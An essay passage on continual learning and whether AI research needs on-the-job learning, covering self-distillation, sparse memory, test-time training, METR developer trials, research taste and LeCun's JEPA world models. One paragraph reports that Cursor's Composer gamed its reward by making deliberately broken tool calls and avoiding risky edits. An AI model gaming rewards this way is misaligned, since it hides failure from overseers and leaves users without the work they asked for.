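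Self-distillation also works better in larger models. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. Larger models learn more from an example in context, so they make better teachers.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computing power as fine-tuning and did not fully prevent forgetting. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answered directly into one that reasoned step by step. The student model sometimes picked up odd habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

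Self-distillation adds a training stage without changing the network's architecture, so it modifies the current training method rather than replacing it. Its main limitation for learning on the job is that it needs examples from an expert, which an agent working on a new problem seldom has.

### Changing only a few memories

To reduce the 89% loss, Lin and colleagues changed far fewer weights. They replaced one component in the middle of the network with a bank of a million memory slots, each of which holds 1,024 numbers. The model uses only a few of these slots for each token. When it trains on a new fact, the method gives each slot a score:

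(slot's share of memory use for this fact) × log((*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1)).

Here *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and *b* is the number of those batches for which the model used the slot. The team used 1,000 batches. A slot that the model used for all of them scores log(1), or zero, so training does not change it. For a slot that it used for only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which hold about half a million numbers in a network of more than a billion.

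With this method, the model learned the trivia at least as well as with the other methods, but its score on the separate questions fell by only 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA, a popular technique that trains small add-ons to the original weights. Choosing the right slots was essential, since training only the memory bank still caused catastrophic forgetting when every slot the model had used could change.

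Sparse memory replaces part of the network but keeps the usual method of adjusting weights. A developer may not need to start from scratch, because *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pre-trained models and also reports little forgetting. But both projects tested factual questions, and facts are probably the easiest knowledge to confine to a few memory slots. Skill at debugging a training run probably draws on much more of the network.

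### Training while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model train on a text as it reads it. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates its weights:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η∇*L*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ₋₁).

*L*ᵢ is the model's average prediction error on the latest 1,000 tokens, ∇*L*ᵢ shows how that error changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. Over 128,000 tokens, the model makes 128 updates. The updates change only one component in each layer in the last quarter of the model. A second component beside it stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

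More unusually, Tandon and colleagues look for starting weights that will predict text well after these updates, whereas ordinary pre-training looks for weights that predict well as they are. In effect, they train the model to be good at learning from the text it is given. During training, they run the updates on each text, measure the errors along the way, and adjust the starting weights to reduce those errors.

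The largest model had 3 billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the text slightly better than a transformer that could look back at all of it, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But it was very bad at finding a password hidden in the text.

| Length of text (tokens) | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that can look back at everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
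| Model that trains while reading | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Model that sees 8,000 tokens and does not train | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Share of the text within 8,000 tokens | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The middle rows almost exactly match the last one. The model apparently found the password only when it was still in view, and the weight updates preserved almost nothing of it. The updates helped with general patterns, such as a book's style or subject. An agent that learned this way would still need notes for exact details, like the batch size that stopped a crash.

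In the tests, the model started every new text from the same weights, so its updates did not last. The method is therefore a substitute for a long context window, and would become continual learning only if the updates carried over. The network is almost standard, but the method replaces part of the recipe by changing the pre-training objective and updating the weights during use.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

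Lampinen's suggestion of removing the sharp boundary between context and weights resembles a design from Google. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat a model as a set of parts that learn at different rates. In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in each new token immediately, while the layers that store long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. Nested Learning adds parts that update at rates between these extremes. One might update every 1,000 tokens, another every 100,000 and another every 10 million. The faster parts can then learn the details of today's work, while the slower ones keep what remains useful for longer.

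Behrouz and Mirrokni report that Hope, a proof-of-concept model built on this principle, predicted language and answered common-sense questions better than standard transformers. The underlying paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), attributes forgetting to limited capacity, since a network that compresses its experience must lose something to make room. If so, different update speeds can influence what a network loses but can't prevent the loss unless its capacity grows. Limited capacity is not the only cause, however, because the café model forgot even though a solution to both tasks was available.

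In October 2026, Google Research (2026) announced a further step, the sleep framework, which does provide extra capacity. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works. During use, the model stores new information in its fast parts. It then stops taking input, activates spare weights in a slower part, and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts learned. This gives new knowledge its own space and lets the model clear the temporary weights for reuse. In a second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model generates practice material that mixes knowledge from different fields, filters it, and trains on what is left.

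In one test, a model learned to translate into several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss of skill in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget them. A mathematics test used a model with 8 billion weights. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, studies a similar process, in which a model stores recent context as lasting changes to its weights before the context is cleared. The paper's tests include simple artificial tasks.

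Of the methods described here, Nested Learning comes closest to a paradigm shift, because it changes the network's structure and ends the division between training and use. The sleep framework uses distillation to move knowledge from parts of the network that update quickly to parts that update slowly. This is much like the self-distillation that works in an ordinary transformer, though, so a developer might be able to get many of the same benefits without the new architecture.

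### Updates in working products

Cursor, which makes coding software, already changes a model's weights using its customers' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no ability has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the feedback relevant, because it comes from nearly the same version that Cursor is training.

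In a trial with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded about 10% faster. These gains are modest, but the method is ordinary RL on a faster schedule, and it works on a commercial product.

It is less clear how long the lessons last. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 from the same open model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5, and is training a larger model from scratch. This suggests that Cursor starts from a fresh model for major versions rather than updating one network indefinitely. Data from old sessions can help train the new model, but the learned weights do not carry over.

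Composer also learns from all its users together, whereas Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, offers each customer its own model. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that customers choose an open model, connect it to their software and retrain it on feedback from their work. Trajectory's clients include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models about contract analysis. Trajectory had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, so investors take the approach seriously, but funding is little evidence of how well the models learn.

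The largest labs have used similar language for different things. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs* reports that both companies have introduced features called Dreaming. Anthropic's lets agents review past sessions, and it reportedly helped Harvey's agents complete more tasks. Agents can use such reviews to improve their notes without changing their weights, so the name is not evidence that Anthropic has adopted Google's method.

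### What remains difficult

Even if an update caused no forgetting, the model would still need useful feedback to learn from. Most working sessions end without anyone grading the result. Cursor can check whether a user kept an edit, but people keep bad code when they are in a hurry and discard good code when their plans change. Jackson and colleagues describe this feedback as noisy and say that training on it requires large batches to make progress.

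This is harder for one person or team because they produce less feedback. Suppose users keep 50% of a model's edits and an update raises this to 52%. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 10,000 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. A popular service could collect these 20,000 edits quickly, but a team that receives 50 a day would need 400 days. An assistant can learn faster if someone gives it a clear correction.

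Models also find ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Cursor originally left attempts with invalid tool calls out of training, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. If a model updated itself in a customer's office, there might be nobody watching for such problems.

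A method also needs a way to choose what to keep. The test-time training model learns from every token, including any mistakes in the text, and Tandon and colleagues suggest training on a filtered or rephrased version instead. Titans, the design that Hope builds on, prioritizes surprising information. Surprise is a useful but unreliable clue, because a training run that fails due to a typo may be very surprising and still not worth remembering.

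Separate weights for each customer would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so 10,000 customers would need 10 petabytes. It would also be harder for servers to process different customers' requests together. Add-ons a thousandth of the model's size would reduce the storage to 10 terabytes, but the model could learn less. If customers shared one model, its updates could pass one company's habits or secrets to another. An AI company automating its own research would largely avoid these problems, because all its research agents could share one set of weights.

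It could not avoid having to check the model. An update every five hours makes 1,752 updates a year. If each one cost the model 0.1% of some old ability, almost any test would miss the change, but after a year only

0.999¹⁷⁵² ≈ 17%

of that ability would remain. Comparing every version with the original model, rather than with the previous one, would reveal the decline, but only in abilities that somebody thought to test. Safety evaluations have the same difficulty, since developers design them for models that stay the same after release.

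### Gradual engineering or a missing idea

The experiments are still small compared with learning a job.

| Method | Model size in the main tests | What the model learned | Change to the present recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 7 billion weights | Three skills in succession | Adds a training stage |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Replaces part of one layer |
| Test-time training | Up to 3 billion | One text at a time | Changes pre-training and updates weights during use |
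| Sleep framework | 8 billion in the mathematics test | Several languages, new facts and other tasks | Adds parts that learn at different speeds |

According to Turing Post, a 2026 survey of the field similarly concluded that current methods work in limited settings but do not yet let models learn smoothly across tasks and over time.

Patel expected progress on forgetting to come from gradual engineering, and the evidence favours that view. Several methods greatly reduce forgetting, and all of them still adjust weights by gradient descent. Forgetting also tends to decrease as models grow, and self-distillation improves with scale. If this progress continues, a few additions to current training methods could overcome forgetting without a new paradigm.

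There is much less evidence about learning that builds on itself, which Lampinen considers the main weakness. The self-distillation experiment shows that a model can learn a third skill without losing the first two, but not that the first two made the third easier. The results on facts also don't show that a model can work out from its own failures what it should learn. If an idea is missing, it probably concerns this step, because developers already have several ways to store a lesson once they have it.

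AI systems might also learn to change weights without training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators. They claimed that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. But the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on records of people's earlier experiments.

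### Six months of updates on real work

The six-month trial that would test written memory could also show whether existing ways of changing weights are enough. Alongside the frozen copy with its notes, the research team would work with two copies whose weights are updated. Every night, an automatic process would choose lessons from that day's sessions and train the first copy on them. The second copy would be trained once, at the end, on all the sessions mixed with older data.

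The researchers would test each model on new problems from the team and on a wide range of unrelated abilities, and compare the results with those of the original model. They would also introduce an unfamiliar tool in the first month and a different one of similar difficulty in the sixth. If the model that trained every night learned the later tool faster, its earlier learning would have helped it learn.

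If that model improved steadily, beat the frozen copy and lost none of its other abilities, existing methods would be enough for this kind of work, even if they needed refinement. If it did much worse than the copy that trained once at the end, the problem would be learning things in sequence, and better protection against forgetting might solve it. Sutskever's view would gain the most support if both models finished at about the same level, far below a person who had joined the team on the same day. Forgetting could not explain that gap, because the copy that trained on everything at once would have it too.

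## Which parts of AI research depend on skill learned on the job

A person who joins a research team usually keeps getting better at the job for months. An AI system that cannot do this is at a disadvantage only in work that depends on the skills people gain in that time, and only if it cannot get those skills another way. AI research involves very different kinds of work, so the disadvantage may be large at some steps of a project and absent at others.

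### One project from question to result

Suppose a new employee at an AI company, who has just finished a good degree, wonders whether models would handle long documents better if they were trained on short texts first and then on gradually longer ones.

She first has to decide whether the question is worth three months of work. She can read the published papers, but they mostly report successes, and nobody has told her that two colleagues tried the idea last year and dropped it. Next she designs an experiment that compares the new order with ordinary training on the same texts. Developers usually make the weight updates smaller as training goes on, so the long texts would arrive when the model is learning most slowly. This could spoil the result even if the idea is good. An experienced researcher would probably see the problem at once.

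When she writes the code, she finds that the company's data-loading program requires every text in a batch to have the same length. She can't tell from the program that another team's tests depend on this. She starts the run, and at step 20,000 the model's prediction error jumps. The cause could be a faulty chip, a corrupt file or her new ordering. A colleague who has seen dozens of such jumps glances at the error curve and tells her to check the file.

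The researcher's finished model scores one point higher than the ordinary one. Her colleagues know that two runs can differ by that much because of their random starting weights alone. She then has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, try a larger model or give up. Throughout the project, she also needs to know who can spare computing time and that another group plans to replace the data-loading program next month.

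| Step | Written record of what she lacks | Time until feedback | Could training supply it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Partial, with few failures | Months | Partly |
| Designing the experiment | Good | Hours to days | Mostly |
| Writing the code | Good, except for the reasons behind it | Minutes to hours | General skill, but not this codebase |
| Running and debugging | Good for symptoms, poor for diagnosis | Minutes to days | Yes for small runs, less for the largest |
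| Reading the results | Fairly good | Hours to weeks | Mostly |
| Deciding what to try next | Poor | Weeks | Partly |
| Coordinating with colleagues | Partial, in messages and plans | Days to months | No, because people and plans change |

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors newcomers to the field, sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Most of the feedback times in the table are based on his.

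"Learning on the job" covers three things this employee lacks. The first is knowledge of the codebase and the team, which consists of facts that somebody could write down. The second is tacit skill, which its owner can use but can't fully explain, like that of the colleague who suspected a corrupt file. The third is research taste, which is needed to choose the question and decide when to give up. An AI system might get the facts from its context window and the tacit skill from practice before deployment, and still have poor taste.

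### Whether a codebase holds what an employee knows

Amodei argued that models don't need to learn on the job, mostly because they can read a codebase in one session. Patel objected that most jobs have no written record like a codebase.

Much of AI research leaves records that can serve as a memory. A company can keep its code and the settings, training curves and test results of every past run. Staff who work mostly in writing also leave messages. These records are far better than those Patel's video editors leave.

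But it records what people did better than why they did it. The history of runs might show that the two colleagues stopped after four experiments, but not whether they stopped because the results were bad or because somebody else needed the computers. Karpathy noticed a similar gap in nanochat, his small open project covering every step of building a chatbot like ChatGPT. He told Patel in October 2025 that a programmer builds such a project in chunks rather than writing it from top to bottom, and that the finished code doesn't show this process. Somebody trying to learn how to build one from the code alone would not know where to start.

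Patel also doubted that the tools were as useful as programmers felt they were, citing a trial in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because a company under so much commercial pressure could not fool itself about its productivity. Patel then asked why, if the gains were so enormous, the company with the best coding model did not keep a lasting lead. Amodei answered that a lead was gradually growing, but his estimate of the gains was modest. He thought coding models sped up overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, which had been too little to notice.

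### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR ran the trial that Patel had in mind between February and June 2025, as Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It tests the value of job knowledge fairly directly, because the 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

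*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19% (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), so a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

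Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the models' lack of unwritten knowledge. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. Another said the model could not know that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. AI did better on unfamiliar tasks. A developer who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time thought he would have needed three more hours without AI.

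These comments support Patel's suspicion that people learn things at work that the code doesn't contain. But the models hadn't read all the code either. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines, or 11 million tokens at ten tokens a line, which is more than ten times what even a million-token context window holds. The models were also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The trial can't separate the effects of these problems from the effects of lacking unwritten knowledge.

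In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with a range from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

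METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, puts the time saved at 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer. It deliberately uses some assumptions that favour large savings, to see how much the missing tasks might matter.

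The ten returning developers are the most informative group. They knew their projects at least as well as before, and the tools still ran on models with frozen weights. The ranges are too wide to be sure that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, but if it did, better models and software made up for much of the job knowledge that the AI lacked.

### Faster work and more valuable work

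Even a large time saving on coding tasks would be weak evidence of how much AI helps with the steps that depend on taste. METR (2026) tried to separate the two in a survey of 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive display of their data, which would once have taken far longer but isn't important to the project.

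Both answers may be too high. METR's staff, who know that developers' beliefs differed from the measured results in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in that trial.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, discusses a related puzzle. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that writing code used to take a share *f* of their time, and that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they could produce at most

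1/(1 − *f*)

times as much. If coding took half their time, the limit would be double. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven eighths of it. Since that seems too high for researchers, they have probably found ways to do less of the other work for each piece of code, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old.

### Where agents failed on nanochat

Karpathy's work on nanochat is closer to AI research than most of the tasks in METR's trials. He spent a little over a month writing about 8,000 lines of code. At the time, he wrote on social media that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been "net unhelpful" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

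Karpathy had written his own code to share training updates among eight GPUs. In one of the failures, the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component most programmers use. They also filled the code with unnecessary error handling and called outdated functions. He found them useful for routine code. They also helped him rewrite one part in Rust, a programming language he barely knew, because he already had a working version in another language and tests to check the new one against.

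Missing job knowledge doesn't explain these failures well. Nanochat fits in a context window, and Karpathy sometimes pasted all of it into GPT-5 Pro. The agents could see his routine but followed habits from their training instead. A new colleague might have made the same mistake once and then accepted the correction.

This matters for research because a new method often departs from the usual code. Patel said that agents seemed to be worst at the kind of programming that people expected them to automate at AI companies. Karpathy agreed, and said this was one reason he expected slower progress than many others did.

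Karpathy has since changed his mind about the tools. By March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months, Ma reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026). Karpathy dates the change to December 2025, two months after he described the failures to Patel. No new way of learning on the job arrived in those two months, so better models and tools of the same kind probably fixed what had looked like a deep weakness. However, he still tells the agents what to build, and he can recognise when they have built it badly.

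In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject well, but the difference between intermediate and expert users was modest. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. These results suggest that users need to know the field but that years of experience add fairly little, at least for the work people currently give these agents, though the work they don't hand over may be different.

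### How researchers acquire taste

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the judgement behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as choosing the problem, noticing which odd result deserves a closer look, or seeing which experiment will settle a question. He thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, and he compares the process to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months to find out whether the idea behind it was good. Someone who finishes a project every four months will have only 30 outcomes to learn from after ten years.

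Nanda therefore advises researchers to get more data and learn more from it. They should write down what they expect before each experiment and, if they were wrong, work out whether the cause was bad luck, poor execution or poor judgement. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, they should guess the answer. If the mentor disagrees, they should repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they have it right. Nanda likens a mentor's advice to labelled training examples, and doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning. Reading published papers also helps if researchers predict the results first, but papers leave out most failures.

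A model could do much of this learning before deployment. It can read far more papers than any person and practise predicting their results. It can also produce more results of its own than a person can. A thousand agents that each finished a project every two weeks would generate 26,000 a year. If training could turn those results into better judgement, the model would have an advantage over a person who had learned from 30, even if it learned far less from each one.

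The results would teach the agent mainly about two-week projects. Running more copies of it wouldn't reveal any sooner whether a line of research pays off after two years. Nanda also warns that taste from one field often transfers poorly to another, and that newcomers usually become confident in their ideas well before their ideas are good. An agent that graded its own projects could make this overconfidence worse.

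Beginners who lack research taste can rely on somebody else's. Nanda advises them to extend an existing paper or ask a mentor for a problem. OpenAI's "research intern" works similarly, since people choose its tasks. A model can therefore be useful in research for a long time without good taste of its own, as long as somebody with taste chooses its tasks, but full automation removes that person.

### Training on records of researchers' work

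AI companies might avoid the need for learning on the job by training models on what their own researchers have already learned. Every failed run that an engineer repaired could become a practice problem. The model would be given the logs up to the point where the error jumped and asked to identify the cause, with the engineer's repair as the answer. Engineers could create thousands more problems by breaking small runs on purpose. To teach research taste, the company could give the model the experiments a team considered in January and ask it to predict which would look worthwhile by April.

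Training a model on a company's past work could work well for debugging, because faults recur and the answers can be checked. Research taste is harder to learn this way, because the company only has results for the experiments people chose to run. A model trained on those choices can learn to imitate the team, but it gets no evidence about good ideas the team turned down.

Training is also a poor way to store exact details. Karpathy calls what a model keeps in its weights a "hazy recollection" of its training text, and compares the context window to working memory. Patel compares the storage in each for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Training on 15 trillion tokens leaves room for only about 0.07 bits per token in the weights, while the context window stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. This comparison doesn't measure how much the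 model understands, but it suggests that records are most useful when training turns them into general habits and the agent can also look up particular facts in them as needed.

The biggest limit is that methods change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of what a company knows about training models stops being useful each year. Of the lessons in five years of evenly spread records, the share that still applies is

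(1 − 2⁻⁵) / (5 ln 2) ≈ 28%.

Some of what a model learns from a company's old projects may do harm. Karpathy's agents had learned the usual way of connecting GPUs so thoroughly that they kept trying to change a setup that did it differently, and a model trained on old projects could likewise keep returning to the company's old methods. The company would also have the fewest records of the newest methods, where an automated researcher would most need good judgement.

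When a method is new, neither people nor AI systems have much experience with it, so an AI system wouldn't start behind. But after working with the method for a month, a person will have learned something that no earlier record contains. A company could keep its models up to date by training them on each day's work, much as Cursor retrains on its users' sessions every few hours. That would be a form of continual learning, so relying on it would mean accepting that the models need continual learning. And as AI systems take over more of the work, the new records will increasingly describe what agents did, so the models will have fewer human decisions to learn from.

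### Where learning on the job seems dispensable, helpful or necessary

Learning on the job seems unnecessary for most experimental design, coding and analysis of results. Training can supply the general knowledge needed to avoid the employee's trap with the size of the weight updates, and she could discover the random variation between runs by repeating one. A model can read the code it needs and use quick feedback to correct mistakes within a session. The results from METR's returning developers and Karpathy's change of mind both suggest that agents have improved at this work without lasting memory.

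Skill learned on the job helps with debugging and coordination. Practice on small broken training runs can teach a model to suspect a corrupt file, but the largest runs may fail in ways that small ones don't, and there are too few of them to practise on. A system that remembered the last such failure would save time on the next. To coordinate, an agent needs to know this month's plans and who depends on which program. Notes and searchable messages could provide most of that, as long as people write down the reasons behind the plans.

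The case that AI systems need to learn on the job is strongest for choosing research questions and deciding when to abandon them, when the field has moved beyond its written records and there is nobody whose research taste the system can rely on. The system would then have to draw lessons from its own recent projects and use them to decide what to try next. Good notes might be enough if those lessons can be put into words, but Nanda describes much of taste as a feeling of excitement or boredom that builds up over many projects, which is hard to write down.

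## Whether AI research, being digital, needs a world model

An experienced researcher decides what to try next partly by imagining how an experiment would turn out. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that AI systems need a similar ability, a world model, and that language models are the wrong way to get one. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). He therefore has a financial interest in this argument, as Sutskever and Amodei have in theirs.

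### Why LeCun thinks language models are not enough

LeCun accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the Mathematical Olympiad. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why it still can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can.

As part of his answer, he calculates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all of a language model's training text. He thinks that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. But the evidence from people born blind suggests that sight itself is not essential.

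The other part concerns planning. LeCun says that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, with no way to predict what the action would do. A planner instead tries out actions in a world model and chooses the ones with the best predicted outcome. He defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the result. Like Sutton, he wants AI to learn how the world responds to actions, but he would use reinforcement learning only to correct the system when a plan doesn't work out as predicted.

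In a September keynote, which Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces in Chinese, LeCun said that training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence, however well models score in mathematics and coding. He advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models. His claim is about general intelligence, so it applies to automated AI research only if that research needs abilities that language models lack.

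### How JEPA predicts

Predicting video pixel by pixel is often impossible. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody outside the shot walks in, and nothing in the current frame reveals this. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores the details.

An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers *z*ₜ, called its representation. A predictor *F* takes this representation and an action *a*ₜ, and predicts the next representation. In simplified form, training lowers

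‖*F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ*R*(*z*).

The first term is the prediction error. Alone, it would allow a useless solution in which the encoder gives every observation the same representation, so the predictor is always right. The second term prevents this by penalising representations that are too alike, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so the encoder tends to drop unpredictable details and keep those that matter for what happens next.

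To plan, the system encodes its goal as *g* and searches for a series of actions whose final predicted representation is as close to *g* as possible. Over many steps, though, small prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans becomes enormous. LeCun's solution is to plan at several levels. Someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris doesn't plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, but starts with the need to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street.

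### What JEPA systems can do so far

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun and other AMI researchers, built such a hierarchy in *H-JEPA*. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. Each higher level predicts over steps twice as long as those of the level below and passes its predicted states down as goals. The higher levels no longer represented the robot's leg positions but still represented its location, although nobody had specified which mattered. Success rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, but a fourth level didn't help. The three-level system did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to videos of real robots, but they only compared its plans with recordings and did not use it to control a robot.

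Meta developed V-JEPA 2 while LeCun was there, and the model has controlled real robot arms. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that the model learned from more than a million hours of video and only about 62 hours of robot data. It then completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

Other recent results are mixed. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a new JEPA raised success rates from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) found that, for driving, existing JEPA world models were either accurate but too computationally demanding to run, or light enough to run but too weak for planning. The paper's new version was about 100 times faster at similar accuracy, and its plans ended an average of 2.8 to 4 metres from goals 20 metres away.

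LeCun also tells researchers to abandon generative models, which produce text, images or other data in full. But *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a generative model at the top level of its planner to propose states the planner could reach next. The best physical planners may combine generative and non-generative models.

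These systems are promising for robots, but they all deal with moving around or handling objects. None of them predicts the result of an AI experiment, so they don't show that an automated AI researcher needs JEPA.

### Why AI research might be an exception

AI research consists largely of writing code and text. Its experiments return numbers, such as a model's prediction error, which an agent can read without seeing or touching anything. When an agent can't predict a result, it can run the experiment to find out. It could therefore improve AI systems without being able to predict physical events, such as a cup breaking when it falls off a table.

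LeCun's own slides support part of this reply, since he writes there that generative prediction "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences", and code is such a sequence. Astra's later success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a language model can work out how a digital environment responds to its actions.

But an agent can run an experiment instead of predicting its result only if it can afford the experiment. Suppose an agent is considering 20 changes to a training method and can include or leave out each one. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. At $10 each, small tests of every combination would cost about $10 million, and they might not show which would work best in a large model. If a large run costs $5 million, a budget of $20 million pays for only four, so the agent has to predict which four combinations are worth testing at that scale.

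An AI researcher therefore needs a world model even on LeCun's definition, which does not require the system being predicted to be a physical object. Here the system is a training run, and the interventions are changes to code or data. Whether language models can automate AI research depends partly on how well they can predict the results of its experiments, which researchers have begun to measure.

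### Predicting which research idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's tests. Their system searched older papers for relevant evidence and used a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs.

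| Test | Pairs | System's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas in several fields | 1,585 | 77% | 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training |
| Published ideas about language models | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 50% for a coin toss |

The comparison with experts is less decisive than it looks. If the best expert on each topic had answered instead of the majority, the experts' accuracy would have been 60%, with two fewer pairs correct than the system. The experts also spent an average of nine minutes on each answer, much less than researchers usually spend thinking about their own projects. The result on unpublished ideas matters most, because the system could not have seen the answers, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

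In the published pairs, the system might also have learned to recognise which idea a paper's authors were promoting. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea made little difference. But the system favoured complex and specialised ideas, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may use other shortcuts they did not find.

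The untrained models' scores may understate their ability. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. Still, training on past results clearly made a large difference. Training the model to explain its predictions did not help, perhaps because the explanations it learned from were poor.

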